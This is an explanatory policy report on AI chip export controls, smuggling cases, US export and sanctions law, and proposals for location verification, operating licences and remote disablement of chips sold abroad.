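# Using AI chip controls for sanctions enforcement and post-sale revocation

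## AI chip exports, smuggling and the controls proposed for chips

AI chip controls are rules and technical features that govern where advanced AI processors may go and who may use them. The United States has restricted exports of these processors to China since 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. Lawmakers and researchers have responded by proposing controls on the chips themselves: location checks after delivery, operating permissions that expire, and remote shutdown. A government could also use these features to disable chips it had allowed a foreign buyer to purchase, if it later sanctioned that buyer or its relations with the buyer's country broke down.

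"AI chip" here means a data-centre processor that trains or runs AI models and is covered by export controls. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the largest share of AI chips and relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make them. Other firms, such as Super Micro Computer, build the chips into servers and sell them to data-centre operators and cloud companies. Some of these customers are "neoclouds", newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. Renting complicates export controls because a customer can use chips in another country over the internet without any chip crossing a border.

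### Export controls and sanctions

Officially, the restrictions serve national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department requires a licence for goods that could add significantly to another country's military potential or to nuclear proliferation, and it treats the transfer of advanced AI chips to China as an unacceptable risk, according to the Justice Department's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records two arguments that senators made at the hearing on 3 December 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to keep American AI technology out of the hands of the Chinese military. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, spoke of a race to control machine intelligence that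 one side will win. Scott's argument is broader than Warren's because a race gives Washington grounds to worry about any large stock of chips in the rival's camp, even if its owner uses it peacefully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, applies the policy through export licences, which are legal permissions to ship a given product to a given buyer. The US government still allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

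Export controls restrict goods based on what they are, where they are going, who will receive them and how they will be used, while sanctions restrict dealings with a particular person, company or country. The Treasury Department administers most US sanctions. A chip exporter that complies with export controls can still break the law by selling an office printer to a firm under full sanctions.

The two overlap where BIS restricts named companies. It keeps the Entity List, a public list of companies to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. It can also send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, describes as the formal way of telling a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer. These tools work best before a sale, because refusing an export licence stops a shipment but does not prevent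 the use of a chip that has already arrived.

### The smuggling record

Diversion means moving a chip, or access to it, to a place or user that the export rules do not allow. Smuggling is diversion of the physical chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used model.

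The low end of that range is the best supported, because it rests on diverted or missing chips that appear in indictments and investigative reporting. It equals roughly a quarter of the computing power that China acquired through legal imports or domestic production, which implies that those sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips made up about a third of all China's AI computing power on the median estimate and more than half on the highest. The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, which is about what one would expect when most smuggling leaves no record.

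Other evidence is rougher. Researchers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but the researchers thought the data patchy and probably unreliable. In customs data for 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since trade statistics often disagree for more ordinary reasons.

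In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The Justice Department alleges that the three had a company in Southeast Asia pose as the end user, and that this company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the front company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went this way in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the front company bought, although news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors have proved none of these allegations in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators,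 as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

The allegations most relevant to chip controls concern inspections. Prosecutors say that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, in a rented warehouse that Super Micro's own auditors inspected in August 2025. Before a later visit by Commerce Department inspectors, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies, and surveillance cameras filmed them. Such replicas can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but they would fail a check that requires a response from the chip itself, because they contain no working chip. A week after the charges, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some means of verifying that exported chips have not been diverted, and the case had given it new urgency, according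 to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Less is clear about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean police in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which continues.

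Nobody has established that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the company describes its business as legitimate and lawful, and that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that Nvidia found no proof of smuggling either. However, AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that servers often sat in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Huang told senators his staff came to suspect Megaspeed of hiding some of them.

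The Megaspeed case also shows how little a seller or a government could do about chips already delivered. According to the Nvidia spokesperson Gioino quotes, BIS had neither put the company on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it, so Nvidia's block was voluntary. The block applied to future sales and shipments but could not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

In one smaller case, the Justice Department alleges an attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). Another smaller case involves four US residents and Nvidia GPUs (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). By November 2026 the department counted seventeen defendants in six investigations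 under the Trump administration.

For years Nvidia said it had no evidence of such diversion. Huang abandoned that position in December 2026, first in an eleven-hour closed interview with two House committees and two days later in public before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the senators that, to his regret, he did think smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. AP quoted him as placing the diversion far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

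Huang conceded only that smuggling happens. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them, and did not concede that Megaspeed was guilty. Still, he had strong commercial reasons not to admit that smuggling happens, and his admission removes the simplest argument against controls on the chip, that there was no problem for them to solve. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he mentioned Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia technology for detecting smuggled chips, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". On the day of the hearing, Scott signalled support for adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

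### Three features

Proposals for controlling a chip after delivery come down to three features.

- **Location verification** is any method of checking where a chip is after delivery, whether by a signal that the chip answers, a software report or a visit from an inspector.
- An **operating licence** is a digitally signed permission that a chip needs in order to keep running at full speed, and that expires unless someone renews it. It has nothing to do with an export licence, which is a legal document and concerns shipment.
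- **Remote disablement** is a command, or a withheld renewal, that stops or slows a chip from a distance.

Location verification provides information, and someone must then decide how to act on it. The other two controls act on the chip directly, and they give power to the key holder, the party that controls the cryptographic key used to sign the licences or commands. The key holder might be the chipmaker, a government agency or a joint body. The issuing state is the government with legal power over the chipmaker or key holder, which in practice mostly means the United States.

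### Four cases

Whether switching off a chip looks like law enforcement or like coercion depends on how its owner came by it and what has happened since. Four situations cover the ground:

1. **A smuggled chip.** Someone has taken the chip to a place where the export rules do not allow it, as prosecutors allege of the Super Micro servers.
2. **A lawful buyer who breaks the terms of sale.** The buyer had permission to import the chip but then, for instance, rents it to a customer whom the export licence excludes.
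3. **A lawful buyer who comes under sanctions later.** The buyer has kept to the terms, and the issuing state puts it under sanctions for some other reason, such as its new owners or its dealings with a third country.
4. **A lawful buyer whose country comes under sanctions or realigns.** Here the buyer may have done nothing at all. Realignment means that its government has moved towards a rival of the issuing state, with or without formal sanctions.

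Post-sale revocation means ending or reducing the use of a chip that was lawfully sold and delivered. It can happen in every case except that of a smuggled chip, and it is hardest to justify to buyers who have met their obligations.

The public argument for chip controls has been about smuggling almost throughout. The text of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed calls for verification of whether a product "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", in the passage that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A buyer who later comes under sanctions has diverted nothing. Its chips are in the building named on the export licence, and a location check on them would come back clean. (So would a check on chips that a buyer rents out over the internet to a forbidden customer, which is one reason why remote access worries Congress separately.)

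Operating licences and remote disablement have no such built-in limit. If the key holder withholds a renewal, the chip slows or stops in the same way whether the reason is smuggling, a breach of contract, a new entry on a sanctions list or an election result in the buyer's country. The cryptography does not restrict the reasons for withholding a renewal, so any limit has to come from the law, the contract or the choice of key holder. The question is whether features that lawmakers and engineers justify as measures against smuggling would in practice be used against buyers who have broken no rule.

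### A running example

Suppose an operator in a friendly country that has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, such as Malaysia or Indonesia, buys 20,000 AI chips for $800 million and expects to use them for five years. The operator has an export licence, keeps the chips in its own data centre and rents them only to customers the licence allows.

These round, illustrative numbers come to $40,000 a chip, including the chip's share of its server but not the building, electricity or staff. Spread evenly over five years, the total cost of $800 million is $160 million a year, or about $440,000 a day. If the chips stopped for good at the end of the second year, the operator would have paid $480 million for use it never got. Even spreading probably overstates the value of the later years, because newer, faster chips push down the rent that old ones can earn. But the $480 million also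 leaves out lost profit, penalties owed to customers and the cost of finding replacements, all of which could be large if the operator had borrowed to buy the chips.

At the same price per chip, the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 would have held roughly 13,000 chips, so the purchase is similar in scale to a large smuggling run. But the operator has smuggled nothing and broken no terms. It could lose the use of its chips to post-sale revocation only if the US government sanctioned it, or if its country came under sanctions or changed sides.

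## How export law and sanctions reach chips already sold

American export law still applies to AI chips after they are sold. A company that owns and operates 20,000 chips in Malaysia or Indonesia may need US permission to sell them within the country, ship them abroad or put them to certain new uses, but not to keep running them as before. The law affects installed chips mostly through penalties and by cutting off later supply and service. Its main ban on use applies only after a violation has occurred.

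### Jurisdiction over the chip

BIS regulates exports under the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover any item in the United States and any item of American origin anywhere in the world, regardless of who holds it. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so BIS also relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends the regulations to goods made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule left this scope unchanged.

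Three kinds of event can require an export licence. An export sends the chip out of the United States, and a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the chip's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can need a new licence even if it hasn't moved.

BIS sets some licence requirements by destination and others by user or use. End-use controls apply when the party making the transfer has "knowledge" of the restricted use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so someone who deliberately avoids finding out can still count as knowing. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement for AI chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the official list of countries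 under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement applies wherever the company is located. An exporter therefore needs a licence to ship AI chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

An export licence can also bind the buyer through its conditions. Under a rule published on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews H200 sales to China case by case, caps their volume and sets several other terms. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers in the years after delivery to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including Russia, Iran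 and North Korea. BIS can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, but that only stops shipments that have not yet gone out.

The Entity List also restricts the supply of chips, spare parts, replacement servers and some software. A listed company keeps the chips it already has, and they continue to work. In 2025 BIS extended these limits to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Under such a rule, a buyer could become subject to Entity List limits simply because a listed company had bought half of it.

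### General Prohibition Ten

One provision, General Prohibition Ten, does forbid use. Anyone who knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with an item may not sell, buy, finance, store, move, service or use it. The ban covers people who had no part in the original violation. A technician in Jakarta who repairs a server knowing that it was smuggled commits a new violation, and so does a firm that runs models on it with the same knowledge.

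BIS has already applied this reasoning to the use of AI chips, though Chinese rather than American ones. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that in May 2025 the agency warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, risked violating US export controls and could lead to fines or imprisonment. BIS argued that the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology and without the necessary licence, so anyone who used them would be using the product of a violation.

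The May 2026 guidance also suggests that BIS thinks the law reaches chips already in use. BIS restated the headquarters requirement, then added that bona fide data-centre operators need not cease the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Those words closely follow the list in General Prohibition Ten. BIS would have had little reason to reassure operators about use if it thought the law didn't apply to it, and it can withdraw that reassurance.

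The prohibition applies only to someone who knows that a violation connected with the particular item has occurred or is expected. A company that discovers a past violation can disclose it and ask BIS for permission to keep using the goods. BIS can issue a denial order against a company that has broken the rules or is about to. The order's standard terms bar others from servicing any covered American export that the company owns or controls, including equipment it bought lawfully.

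### Sanctions on the owner

Most modern US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict dealings in foreign property after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then names the targets. A target's property becomes "blocked" if it is in the United States or in the possession or control of a US person, a term that includes American companies and their foreign branches. Whoever holds it must freeze it. The target keeps legal title but cannot use, sell or move the property without the Treasury's permission. The same rules apply to any company at least half owned by blocked persons.

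The effect of sanctions on an AI chip therefore depends largely on whose building it is in. If the operator keeps its chips in its own hall in Malaysia, no American company possesses them, so none has to freeze them. If the operator had instead placed its 20,000 chips in a data centre run by an American firm, which supplies the power and cooling, that firm would have to freeze them when the sanctions took effect. It could also no longer serve their owner unless the Treasury allowed a period for winding down. This is the closest that existing sanctions law comes to switching off lawfully bought chips, and it requires no special hardware feature.

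Blocking orders also forbid US persons to provide funds, goods or services to the target. Nvidia could not give the target technical support, an American server maker could not honour its warranty, and American customers could not rent the target's chips. Foreign companies that keep supporting the target risk being sanctioned themselves. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) clarified that export controls cover certain software keys that allow the use of an item. Whether renewing a chip's operating licence would count as a controlled export or a banned service is still an open question.

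### The rule of November 2026

Renting out computing power over the internet used to fall largely outside these rules. BIS advised as early as 2009 that this is a service, not an export of the computer.

Under the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025. The rule would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, with easy terms for close allies and national quotas for most other countries. The basic quota was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and the operator's purchase would have used two fifths of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) examines that press release. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen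 months.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally rescinded it. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until January. In the press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury, which runs sanctions and blocks foreign companies' property, has therefore also helped write the rules on what foreign companies may do with their chips.

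The rule's main provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if the party knows they are for a data centre that will give "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. BIS decides applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

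"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the regulations' measure of a chip's speed. TPP starts from the multiply-accumulate step, the basic operation of a neural network, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, at peak) × (bit length of the numbers)

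and BIS takes the highest value the chip reaches at any bit length. An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 494.5 × 16 gives 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so the threshold falls between the 758th H100 and the 759th.

The 759 chips are 3.8% of the operator's 20,000. They fill about 95 eight-chip servers and account for $30 million of the $800 million cost. About 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000, would be enough to reach the threshold. TPP is a rate, so the threshold depends on how much hardware customers can use, regardless of how long they use it. Separate sites can count together if they share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

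#### Changes after delivery

For chips already sold, the rule matters mainly because it covers changes of use. Suppose that in its second year the operator rents 800 of its chips to the Malaysian arm of a Chinese company. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but the operator would still need a licence under section 744.24, because a change from a permitted end use to a restricted one counts as an in-country transfer. A later owner who had no part in the original sale would also need a licence for such a change. Building the chips into foreign-made equipment would not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

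Data centres that already served such customers before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not threaten to stop the chips they already have, probably because a service already under way involves no new event that the regulations could call a transfer. Restricting future supply is then the obvious way to put pressure on them. For a neocloud that plans to buy a new generation of chips every year or two, losing that supply could be worse than losing the Chinese customer.

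The rule also contains assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered firms remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable. If an earlier deployment was lawful, its operator has 90 days to apply for a licence. If it broke the 2023 headquarters requirement, General Prohibition Ten already applies to the chips, and anyone who knows of the violation should not use or service them.

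The 2023 requirement covers chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company, and BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of it. An operator could reply that it bought the chips for itself, that BIS had long treated renting as a service, and that the government would hardly have needed a new rule in 2026 if the old one had covered remote access. The operator seems to have the better argument if it bought the chips for general rental, but its case is much weaker if it built a data centre for a single Chinese client.

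#### The five countries

The rule's new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American, as long as the exporter files the required reports. An American cloud company could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a local operator would have to apply for one.

The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the foreigners involved. All of these measures restrict future trade.

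### The four cases

General Prohibition Ten forbids knowingly using a smuggled chip anywhere in the world, so the law already requires such a user to switch it off. But US courts can do little to a Chinese firm in China. US authorities can prosecute people who come within reach, seize goods that pass through US ports and add the companies involved to restricted-party lists. A customer that bought a server third-hand without knowing its history has broken no rule until it learns of the violation or deliberately avoids learning of it.

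**A lawful buyer who breaks the terms**

If the operator rented out those 800 chips without a licence, General Prohibition Ten would forbid their further use. The prohibition covers items connected with the violation, so the other 19,200 chips would probably be unaffected, although that is harder to argue if all 20,000 work as one cluster. Wilful violations carry up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. The operator could also face a denial order. It has bank loans, foreign customers and plans to buy more chips, so it has far more to lose than a smuggler in China and would probably stop.

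If a buyer acquires chips lawfully and comes under sanctions later, no violation has occurred in connection with the chips, so General Prohibition Ten does not apply. If BIS puts the buyer on the Entity List, it loses access to new chips and parts. If the Treasury blocks it, it also loses American support, American customers and most dollar payments. But chips in its own building can lawfully keep running until they wear out. Faults would gradually reduce the number of working chips and their software would become outdated, but neither would do much harm in the first weeks. The position would be very different for chips held by an American company.

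A buyer may acquire chips lawfully before its country comes under sanctions or realigns. Comprehensive sanctions, like those on Iran, ban the supply of nearly all American goods and services to a country, so the buyer would lose roughly what it would if it were sanctioned itself. The US government can also restrict exports to a country without imposing sanctions. In December 2021, the Commerce Department moved Cambodia into Group D:5, citing the growing influence of China's military there as one reason.

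If Malaysia joined the group, section 744.24 would treat the operator and all its Malaysian customers as companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. An operator renting more than 758 H100s to those customers would then be providing the service that the rule restricts, although it had changed nothing. BIS might well treat it like the data centres that already have Chinese customers, setting a deadline and threatening to cut off its supply if it missed it.

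American aircraft in Russia show that export law needs a violation before it can restrict the use of goods sold lawfully. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required a licence to fly many Western-built aircraft into Russia. The next month, BIS published a list of planes that had apparently flown there without one and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them risked breaking General Prohibition Ten. Airlines had acquired the planes lawfully, but each unlicensed flight into Russia was a re-export and therefore a violation. A chip that stays where it was installed is not re-exported, so its continued use would not create the same violation. Russian airlines also kept many of the planes flying, which suggests that a ban on use achieves little without physical control.

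### Orders to the chipmaker

None of these rules requires a chipmaker to disable a chip it has sold, even a smuggled one. General Prohibition Ten would stop Nvidia from knowingly servicing a smuggled server, and a blocking order would stop it from supporting a sanctioned customer. Both only require the company to withhold help, and most chips now in use keep running without it. A chip whose operating licence needed regular renewal would stop or slow without any command if its maker withheld the renewal.

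The government might not need a new statute to go further. IEEPA empowers the President to "direct and compel", as well as prohibit, the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest, as long as the person or the property is subject to US jurisdiction. Nvidia is subject to US jurisdiction, so the act's wording arguably allows an order requiring it to disable a sanctioned company's chips, though no court has ruled on such an order. A company challenging one could argue that Congress meant to let Presidents freeze foreign property, which preserves it for its owner, but not disable it abroad.

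BIS has an easier route for future sales, because it can attach conditions to export licences. Since November, most AI chip sales to local companies in the five countries have needed a licence. BIS could require these buyers to accept regular location checks, or an operating licence that the chipmaker may decline to renew. An operator that signed would have agreed in advance to lose its chips in the circumstances the conditions named, so BIS would not have to invoke emergency powers.

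## Location verification: what it reveals and what it cannot switch off

Regular location checks are the mildest condition BIS could attach to an export licence for a foreign buyer. They are also the only proposed chip control that Nvidia already plans to require of many foreign customers. A check shows roughly where a chip is, and usually which chip it is, but it does not stop or slow the chip.

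### Timing a signal

GPS would be the obvious way to locate a chip, but satellite signals are unreliable inside data centres and easy to fake. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, faking them costs as little as $200. The institute prefers delay-based verification, which times how long a chip takes to answer a message:

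1. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and returns the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server stops the clock when the answer arrives and checks the signature against the maker's records, to confirm that this particular chip replied.
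4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The formula is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

where the division by two allows for the journey out and back.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in ordinary optical fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Both limits rule out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. An answer from there would take at least 12.5 milliseconds, even over a straight link at the full speed of light. China also occupies reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands,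 about 1,400 km away, but they are unlikely sites for a data centre.

The test can show that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because an owner can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. If a congested line in Malaysia stretched the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the test would show only that the chip was within 4,500 km of the server, a circle that includes Beijing. The check would then fail to clear a chip that was where it should be. Adding servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

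Verifiers can narrow the area further by comparing the chip's response time with typical delays on known routes. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method. The finer estimates are easier to cheat, because a smuggler with a private cable can avoid the congestion of the public internet. The chip then answers faster than the verifier expects and appears closer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light doesn't have this weakness, but it leaves a much larger area where the chip could be.

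*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a central system that checks chips' locations with timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The researchers think it would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's estimate that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At that accuracy, they can easily tell Malaysia from China but cannot tell neighbouring data centres apart, and they might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

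Smugglers have two other ways around the check. They could copy the secret key out of a chip and leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the landmark servers while the chip worked in China. Copying the key takes far more skill than moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, but a government might manage it. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip from the servers. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, so investigators would have a reason to visit its last known address, but they wouldn't know where it went.

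Location verification need not cost much. IAPS estimated that a software-only system could be set up and run for several years for less than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each annually. Even $12.5 million, which would cover a worldwide network for a year, is under 2% of what the operator with 20,000 chips paid for them. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using rented cloud servers as landmarks.

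Nvidia's trade association has called the required tracking potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

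### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tool started as maintenance software. Nvidia first described it in 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to spot overheating, power surges and failing parts. It became generally available for free in 2026.

The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent streams readings on chip use, temperature, power and errors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. The agent also collects details of the server's software, network and disks. Nvidia publishes the agent's code, so customers can check what it sends. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

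Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, in which the chip proves its identity and condition cryptographically. Once a day, or on request, the chip signs measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. An Nvidia server compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the chips involved in much of the recorded smuggling.

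A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where it is. On the dashboard, customers sort their own machines into "compute zones", which can stand for a data centre, a state or a country, so the place name is whatever the customer entered. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses signal delay (latency). If so, it includes some form of the timing check. Nvidia does not explain in its announcement how the tool verifies location. Whether it uses timing or relies only on customers' labels matters because a dishonest operator could mislabel a compute zone in minutes.

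On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presented the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would keep checking customers' sites in person. If the operator in Malaysia or Indonesia enrolled its 20,000 chips, that total would rise by at most a fifth.

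According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, what happens to an operator that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside its audits. Nvidia also published no total for the chips it has sold, so nobody can work out what share the 100,000 represents. The announcement does not make clear whether a neocloud must enrol chips it already owns or only those it buys from now on.

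A buyer can refuse to install the software, but Nvidia would most likely stop selling to it, as it did with Megaspeed, and the buyer may then have to do without Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

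*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to provide lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, the company will have a fairly complete picture of where a neocloud's chips are and which customers it bought them to serve.

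As Nvidia describes it, Fleet Intelligence cannot turn chips off, because its agent is read-only and cannot change how a chip runs. Nvidia also says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled GPUs even if the service showed them running in China.

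### The Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence is a company policy, which Nvidia can change or drop. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of verification. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House.

The 2025 version of the bill would have required high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software authentication as examples. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The deadline would have been 180 days after the bill became law.

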